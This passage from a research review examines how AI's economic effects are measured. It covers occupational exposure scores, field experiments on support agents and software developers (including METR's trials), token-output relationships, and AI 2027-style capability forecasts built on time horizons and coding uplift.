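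The 2023 rule doesn't account for reliability because it assumes equal quality from the start. That assumption leaves out the cost of checking, which was nearly all of the cost of an accepted GPT-5 result on GDPval. Wage weighting counts an exposed task at its full value whether the model succeeds nine times in ten or needs an expert to check every line.

New tasks have no wages attached, so they get no weight. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the government's database has no category for the data workers who label examples for AI models, although AI created much of that work. The same gap leaves out work that AI makes worth doing for the first time, such as checking every contract a company has signed for one risky clause. Korinek and colleagues include new tasks in their model, but as an assumption for each scenario.

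### Ratings that change with the rater

Eloundou's scores depend on the abilities of models from early 2023, but many studies still treat the scores as a fixed property of each job. Lund and colleagues estimate that frontier models now score about 26% higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the GPT-4 model that rated the tasks.

Repeating the ratings with a newer model creates a new problem, because the results depend on which model is used. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three newer models the same rubric and tasks, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the range as 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

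Acemoglu multiplies his inputs, so this uncertainty carries over proportionally to his estimate. With his other inputs unchanged, 14% exposure gives a ten-year gain of 0.46% and 51% gives 1.7%. These gains are rough because the exposure averages aren't weighted by wages.

A stricter rubric reduces the disagreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three models from different companies rule out tasks that need physical work, then score the rest. Their average scores were 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6 out of 100. Their occupation scores had a correlation of about 0.91 to 0.92 with the 2023 β scores, but among tasks that don't need physical work, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. The old and new ratings therefore agree much more about which jobs are done at a desk than about which desk work AI can do.

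*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) required its models to look up evidence before rating tasks. The models moved some tasks from E2 to E1 because agents can now use digital tools without special software. They also rated more tasks as not exposed than GPT-4 had in 2023, probably because GPT-4 had rated borderline tasks as exposed. An updated rating can therefore be lower even though the technology has improved.

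### Did exposure predict what happened to jobs?

Employment as a whole has hardly differed with exposure to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll data from ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6%. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations with the highest 2023 exposure scores. They also cite a study by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025), which used five exposure measures, as evidence that exposed jobs had not declined widely.

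The labour economist Gad Levanon compared two exposure indexes with US employment data for 2025. Exposure correlated with job growth at +0.28 on one index and +0.05 on the other, whereas the correlations would be negative if the indexes predicted job losses. Clerical and sales jobs fell sharply while much professional and managerial work grew, although the indexes rate professional work as at least as exposed. Levanon concludes that the indexes are poor measures, and that studies that used them and found no effect of AI may have failed to detect it.

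Young workers are the main exception. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

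AI may not be the only cause. Brookings notes that exposed occupations also differ in how much companies over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can work remotely, and how tariffs affect them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap shrinks when they control for education, partly predates ChatGPT, and is smaller in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

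Other findings are harder to explain without AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where they use it mainly as an assistant. AI is probably responsible for part of the shortfall, though we can't tell from these data how much.

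Combining or updating exposure scores may improve predictions. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Frank and colleagues in which no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination explained about 30% of the variation between occupations. Dominski and Lee re-rated occupations as models improved and linked 10 points of extra exposure to a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. An effect that large is hard to reconcile with the payroll data, in which the most exposed occupations grew.

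The shortfall among young workers also shows a weakness of wage totals. New graduates earn less than their senior colleagues, so a wage-weighted index gives their jobs little weight, even though their employment has changed the most. The 2023 ratings can't distinguish the two groups, because junior and senior accountants share the same occupation code, task list and score.

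## Field experiments on customer support agents and software developers

Field experiments measure AI's effect on work more directly than exposure scores, which are based on descriptions of tasks, or payroll records, which can show that employment changed without showing why. Researchers compare workers who have an AI tool with similar workers who don't have it yet. Chance or a staggered rollout determines who gets the tool first. Researchers measure output in units the employer already uses, such as customer problems solved or hours per task, so they don't have to convert tokens into work.

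In the two best-known studies of this kind, an AI assistant made customer support agents about 15% more productive, but AI coding tools made experienced programmers 19% slower.

### An assistant for 5,172 support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. A chat takes about 40 minutes, and agents spend most of that time diagnosing the problem.

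The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its makers had trained it further on the company's past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents. During a chat, it suggested replies and links to technical documents. It showed these only to the agent, who could use, edit or ignore them.

Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each agent first needed a three-hour training session, and only two people ran the sessions, so members of the same team got the assistant at different times. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had it with colleagues who were still waiting.

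They needed to be careful, because the simplest comparison is misleading. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, a difference of 47%. But the agents who later got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it, and agents also improve with experience. The researchers separated these effects with the equation

yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β·AIᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

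Here y is the number of chats that agent i resolves per hour in month t. δ absorbs monthly changes that affect everyone, such as tax season, α absorbs each agent's usual level, and X accounts for time on the job. AI is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the assistant's effect, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Adjusting for individual agents and their experience lowered the estimate of β from 0.47 chats an hour (24%) to 0.30 (15.2%).

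Chats became 8.5% shorter, which alone would let an agent handle about 9% more of them. The rest of the gain came mostly from agents handling more chats at once. The share of problems they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

Managers chose who trained first, so the rollout wasn't random. If they had favoured agents who were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high. To check, the researchers replaced the date each agent got the assistant with the date the agent's team first got it. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 chats an hour. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents. Its results were similar, although the researchers couldn't identify the control group and had to compare the pilot's users with everyone else who didn't have the assistant.

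### Novices gained far more than experts

Gains varied widely around the 15% average. Among the least skilled fifth of agents, chats resolved per hour rose by 36%. The most skilled fifth worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little and their chats resolved per hour didn't change significantly. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 chats an hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

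This is probably because the assistant passed on what the best agents already knew. A new agent might not think to ask a customer whether caps lock is on, but the assistant's training data included many chats in which good agents asked that sort of question. Agents seem to have learned some of this themselves. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This held only for agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, and the estimates are noisy because breakdowns were rare.

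An employer can convert the 15% gain into an equivalent number of workers without counting tokens. A thousand agents with the assistant resolve as many chats as 1,152 without it. If the number of customers stayed the same, the company would need about 868 agents to do what 1,000 did before. It might also answer more questions, or hire more novices now that they learn faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring, so they couldn't determine which the company did.

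The study measured use by the share of suggestions that an agent followed, which averaged 38%. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month gained about 10%, while the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25%. The best agents followed suggestions more often over time, even though the suggestions made them only a little faster and slightly lowered the quality of their work. By contrast, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that at the Chinese company Alibaba, agents in the top-performing fifth followed the AI's suggestions 18% of the time, compared with 39% for those in the lowest-performing fifth.

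### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

In the first half of 2025, METR tested 16 open-source software developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

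Each developer listed real work that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and split anything that would take more than two hours into smaller tasks. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it.

Many studies count lines of code or completed changes. Those counts can rise without more work getting done if AI writes longer code or people split the same job into more pieces. METR's trial avoided this problem by fixing each task before randomly deciding whether AI was allowed, so only the time could vary. The developers reported their own times and recorded their screens, which let METR check what they did. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

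METR calculated the change in time as

S = (expected time with AI / expected time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. The 136 tasks with AI and 110 without gave S = +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%), meaning that work took an estimated 19% longer with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the forecasts, and METR's estimate corrects for that.

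Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers believed that AI cut the time to 48 minutes, but AI raised it to about 71 minutes. They misjudged this effect even though they were good at predicting how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

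### What slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, such as why an odd piece of code has to stay as it is. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

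Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's work, and with no activity on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

The evidence was unclear for ten of the causes, including low token use. The developers generated few tokens by the standards of the time, so heavier use might have given better results, but earlier studies that found large gains from AI also involved few tokens. Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. They were therefore more productive by line count, even though they took longer to finish their tasks.

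This is a small trial, and METR warned against applying the result to all programming. The five causes apply to developers who know a large, old project very well. A developer starting a small new project, or working on unfamiliar code, could easily gain from the same tools. That would fit the customer support study, where experienced agents had little to learn from the assistant. A separate test by METR suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out the tests and documentation they require.

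### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers' belief that they had been faster matters beyond this trial because most published figures on AI's benefits come from asking people. The company estimates in an earlier section also rely partly on self-reports.

Some of the developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be one reason they felt faster. Someone who spends forty minutes steering an agent and reading its code may be less tired than after thirty minutes of writing the code themselves, and may remember the job as shorter. Becker and colleagues couldn't establish how much this contributed.

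In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of an eight-hour day works eight times as fast on that task, but adds little value if the project hardly needed the chart.

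Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may like AI more than most. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed on two or more questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could examine public results from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

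METR has also tried to estimate the time AI saves by having a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and guess how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer. The guesses came to 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent. METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit and thinks the true gain is substantially lower, because people use Claude Code for the tasks it does well, including some they would never have done by hand.

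### When developers declined to work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

The trial covered more than 800 tasks and had 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on completion time in either group.

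Some developers refused to join METR's study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the rules.

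A trial can miss most of the gain from AI if developers withhold a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. AI then reduces the total from 20 hours to 15.6, a saving of 22%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of only 5%. This may have happened in the first trial too, since a participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

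METR therefore regards its new figures as probably a lower bound on the gain. It also concluded from participants' comments that developers in early 2026 were likely getting more help from AI than a year earlier, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to save the most time, so their expectations had some predictive value. If developers expected AI to save even more time on the tasks they withheld, the true gain was probably above 6%, but it can't be calculated because they never submitted those tasks.

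Tasks also became harder to time. The 2025 method relied on developers doing one task at a time, but a developer who starts an agent and works on something else while it runs has no obvious way to say how long the first task took.

METR considered several other designs, each with a weakness. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from withholding tasks, but more developers would refuse to take part, and a trial of the same size would be less likely to detect an effect. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing their tasks, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Short, intensive trials with higher pay may be the best option, since more people will give up AI for a few days than for months.

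### When volunteers make AI look better

Selection bias made METR's second trial understate the gain from AI, but it can also make gains look larger than they are. People who adopt AI early are often more productive to begin with, or have work that suits it. Similarly, the support agents who got the assistant were resolving more chats even before they got it.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Anthropic ran that year with researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. The researchers with access started 14% more empirical projects but didn't submit or post more papers. Anthropic also followed researchers who had already adopted such tools by choice, and they produced more research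 than those who hadn't. Studying only these early adopters would have suggested that AI increased finished research, a gain the randomised comparison didn't find.

The trial is not strong evidence that AI doesn't help researchers finish papers. Six months is a short time to start a project and write it up. Access also changed behaviour only moderately, because the control group could use AI too. For example, 42% of those with access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering a tool, and the effect of using it every day could be much larger.

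The largest randomised evidence on programmers comes from three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that, across the three, 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks, with the largest gains for the less experienced. That is about half the 56% speedup in an earlier laboratory test, in which programmers built a simple web server. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that the result of this one short exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it reviewed.

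The 26% increase in completed tasks and METR's 19% slowdown are compatible. The three experiments that found the increase included many newer developers, while METR chose people who had worked on the same project for years. The three experiments were also larger and counted completed tasks, a number that can rise when people split up their work. Other randomised trials in companies have found no significant change in the number of finished code changes, so the 26% increase doesn't apply everywhere.

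### Whether tokens predicted the gains

None of these trials compared workers by the number of tokens they used. The best evidence on tokens and output is observational. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, for five weeks. It matched each engineer's weekly tokens with their commits (saved sets of changes to a project).

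When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits. The relationship is approximately

commits ∝ tokens^0.13

An exponent of 0.13 means that ten times the tokens would be associated with about 35% more commits (10^0.13 ≈ 1.35; interval 7% to 109%). This exponent corresponds to β in Montes de Oca's production model. It is below his range of 0.20 to 0.49, although the uncertainty overlaps with that range.

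Tokens predicted output, but only weakly. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users. Most of the variation was between engineers, some of whom consistently used agents much more than others. Agarwal and colleagues also found that engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked with a newly released model. A fixed conversion rate from tokens to work would have counted this as about 45% more work.

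JetBrains had set no token targets, so its engineers weren't padding their totals as engineers did at the companies with leaderboards. The relationship was weak partly because they used agents for analysis, planning and research, which may never lead to a commit, and up to two fifths of the tokens didn't vary with commits. Some of that work was surely useful, but in a separate survey, technical staff named wrong or poor output most often as the cause of lost time.

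Extra tokens can be worth buying even if output is only weakly related to token use. In the earlier example, a developer who used ten times as many tokens as the average had to produce about 14% more to cover the cost. If commits tracked value and the extra tokens caused the extra commits, 35% more commits would easily be enough, but 7% would not. Neither assumption is safe, and an engineer may use more tokens in a busy week because there is more work to do.

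In two other studies, output also rose much less than use. Agarwal and colleagues cite a company that ordered its engineers to double the number of code changes they completed. The engineers completed 2.09 times as many, while spending on tokens rose at least twentyfold. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) measured use at Microsoft in days. Engineers completed 15% more changes in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks without them, and 50% more when they used them on five days or more.

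The Microsoft researchers also compared early adopters with a forecast of what they would have done without the tools, based on colleagues who never used them. Adopters completed 24% more changes than forecast over four months, and the gain didn't clearly fade. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and found no effect in that period, so the adopters hadn't already been pulling ahead. This is stronger evidence than a plain comparison of users and non-users, but it can't exclude every other difference, such as adopters having a product to ship that spring. The researchers also work for a company that sells one of the tools.

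### From a faster worker to a company's output

A trial of individual workers measures how a particular AI tool affects those workers on the tasks studied. A company's output can rise by less than those workers' output because other people have to handle what the faster workers produce.

Suppose a team writes 40 code changes a week and its senior engineers have time to review 45. If AI lets the team write 60, it can still release only 45, so it releases 12.5% more changes even though its developers write 50% more. The other 15 wait for review, unless the reviewers work faster or check less carefully.

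In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events to study 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully reach the companies' software output or employment. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern in another study, where developers with AI wrote much more code without releasing as much more software. At JetBrains, 55% of the people who answered the question said they had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. A trial that compares individuals would count those hours against the recipient.

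These experiments also can't show whether AI could do the job alone. In each, a person chose when to use the AI and was responsible for the result. When the support assistant lacked data on a topic, it gave no suggestion and the human agent took over. A 15% gain is compatible with an AI that could handle half of all chats alone or none of them.

### Old tools, late results

AI has improved quickly in the time it takes to run and publish a field experiment. The support agents used their assistant in 2020 and 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues released the first version of their study in April 2023, reporting an average gain of 14%, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 2025. By then the model behind the assistant was several generations old, but economists such as Acemoglu were still using results from such early experiments to forecast AI's effect on the whole economy.

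METR published its first developer trial within weeks of finishing it, but the result still became outdated quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A participant in the trial said soon afterwards that the models were already far more capable than those they had started with.

Because of the delay, these experiments probably understate what current tools can do for a worker, but multiplying an old gain by the growth in time horizons wouldn't correct for it. A forty-fold longer horizon doesn't make a developer forty times faster, because the developer still has to decide what to build and check the result. Another obstacle is that randomised field experiments compare having AI with not having it, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out. To measure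 what a newer model adds, researchers would have to randomly give some workers the old model and others the new one. Such a trial would also avoid METR's recruitment problem, since nobody would have to work without AI.

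## AI 2027 and the measures used in capability forecasts

Capability forecasts concern AI that nobody has built yet. They have to estimate when AI will be able to do some kind of work, such as all the programming at an AI company, and how much of that work the company could then get from its computers. Forecasters have mostly used time horizons to estimate the date. To estimate the amount of work, they multiply the number of copies of the AI a company can run by the speed of each copy, a calculation that uses tokens.

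In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario about an invented American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain automates all its coding in March 2027 and has AI far better than people at every mental task by the end of that year. The turning point is the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system with which a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

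AI 2027 gave 2027 as one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive, but its forecasters' median dates were later: 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 for Eli Lifland, and 2033 for three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch.

### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. It starts at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and assumes the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and the shorter recent ones.

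The two forecasters disagreed about how long the horizon would have to be. Jurkovic guessed 1.5 months of working time, or about 250 hours. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, timed with the best people, but that this would correspond to about 10 years on METR's tasks. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

A working year is 2,000 hours, so going from 15 minutes to 10 years is an 80,000-fold increase, or 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 73 months, until April 2031.

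Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Under that assumption, the time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are, so AI reaches every horizon, even an infinite one, by December 2028. The forecast also gives a 10% chance that each doubling would take 10% longer than the one before. The table shows the date under each of the three assumptions, before adjusting for cost or for AI speeding up its own development.

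| Each doubling takes | 10 working years needed (Lifland) | 250 hours needed (Jurkovic) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | early 2039 | February 2031 |
| the same time | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| 10% less than the last | April 2028 | August 2027 |

Lifland's forecast shifts by three years in one direction or eight in the other, depending on the shape of the curve. No result on METR's chart in early 2025 could have shown which shape was right.

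The shrinking-doubling assumption also makes the starting point almost irrelevant. If the best model in March 2025 had managed only tasks that take a person 15 milliseconds, it would have needed another 16 doublings, but the formula would give 43.5 months instead of 36.9. Making the AI 60,000 times worse therefore delays the forecast date by less than seven months, so the forecast depends little on the evidence about AI. Lifland replies in the forecast's appendix that nobody should assume the same chance of faster-than-exponential growth at such a short horizon. In May 2025 he changed the model so that the chance starts lower and rises as horizons lengthen, which moved the median about five months later.

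There are two reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards. For people, the step from a one-month project to a two-month project seems smaller than the step from a one-day task to a two-day task. The AI Futures Project also argues that some AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. A reader of the project's blog objected that a superhuman AI only needs a horizon longer than any task one person could complete in a lifetime, which is finite. The objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the date much, because the date depends mainly on how fast the horizon grows between a week and a few years.

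There is now some evidence on whether the doubling time is shrinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra's, about 20 months later, was about 40 hours, an increase of 5.3 doublings. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months would have given 4.4 doublings and a horizon of 21 hours. The shrinking doubling time would have given 5.6 doublings and 47 hours, which is closer. But a constant doubling time of 3.7 months fits just as well, and METR changed its tasks in between. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that growth in 50% horizons is already well into the faster-than-exponential stage, but only for well-specified software work, where an AI can test its own output and keep trying.

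### The gaps between a benchmark and a job

Lifland put more weight on another method, which starts from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems mentioned earlier. He and Jurkovic expected AI to match the best human scores on it at some point in 2026. They then listed everything that separates RE-Bench from coding at an AI company and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each gap would take to close. These are the median estimates:

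| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger, more complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

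Adding medians gives only a rough total, but it shows where the forecasters differ. Lifland and Jurkovic see the time horizon as the largest gap, while FutureSearch sees it as work without ready-made feedback. METR's later results support FutureSearch. In November 2026, models could finish a week of checkable work but couldn't design a useful evaluation.

Many of the estimates are guesses. Lifland estimated the feedback gap by multiplying several ranges that he had judged by intuition. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini for the result and kept its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right.

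The simulation then brought the forecast date forward by assuming that AI would speed up research as the gaps closed. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, while Jurkovic assumed 5.5. This assumption mattered more than the shape of the curve. When Lifland revised the simulation in May 2025, the median forecast from extending time horizons moved 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029. About 13 of those months came from a better account of diminishing returns, in which each improvement tends to take more research than the last.

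### To 2032 and back to 2027

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a single simulation, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The simulation tracks effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software using it, instead of projecting the horizon forward by date. The group uses METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AI needs before it could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder.

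This simulation predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in 2032, while the old one had predicted 2027 or 2028. The authors attribute most of the shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence. They say only some of the inputs rest on data and the others are "intuitive guesses". Lifland moved his own median from the simulation's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

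Forecast dates then moved earlier again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

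In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons, the group's main measure, had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree so strongly about faster-than-exponential growth that their forecasts can differ enormously.

They now preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The method subtracts one from uplift, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and calculates how long the result takes to double. For example, if engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it, and uplift minus one doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast after six months and nine times as fast after 18. This avoids converting task lengths into jobs. But uplift estimates usually come from asking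 engineers, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the largest change, on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the assessment to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November.

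They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They reached the date for the researcher in several ways:

| What the method extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
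|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | during 2027 |
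| The AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it looks, because several of them depend on METR's report or on what Anthropic publishes about itself. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace was 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by 1.24 to 2.6. The group used 1.2 as one estimate for May 2026, so at the low end AI's contribution would barely have grown in six months. The February date has the weakest support because it comes from simulation runs that the group had recently thought very unlikely, and it moves later when the runs must also match the May figure.

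Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors, and that engineers' reports may be too optimistic. They tried to work out why their earlier model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion. But most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make the true date earlier than those methods predict.

Time horizons played little direct part in the new date and wouldn't have determined it on their own. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, they will reach Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours around September 2027 but Lifland's threshold of 10 working years only in mid-2029. Both dates would be later at the 80% success rate that Jurkovic and Lifland specified, because the 40-hour figure is for a 50% success rate.

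### Copies multiplied by speed

Once AI can do a kind of work, a forecast also needs an estimate of how much of it AI will do. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder in March 2027. The scenario treats them as equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million working at normal speed.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses the same numbers for the automated researchers that come next, and gives each copy a speed of about 400 tokens a second. Together the copies produce 80 million tokens a second. Divided among 1.5 million human equivalents, that is 53 tokens for each second of a top coder's work, or about 190,000 an hour. This is within the range of 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work that Epoch AI used for its digital workers.

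The 200,000 copies would produce about 7 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI had estimated 19 trillion a day for GPT-5 in 2025, and Altman's figure for a leading company was 10 trillion. The workforce that transforms the world in *AI 2027* therefore writes fewer tokens than a real company's chatbots were probably already producing. The difference in impact comes from what the tokens achieve, which a token count doesn't measure.

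Two other well-known forecasts use similar calculations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the chips he expected companies to have by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He assumed that a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute. Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute is about 500 tokens, and at that rate the same number of tokens would equal only 20 million researchers. Aschenbrenner used the calculation to show that huge numbers were plausible and attached little weight to the exact figure.

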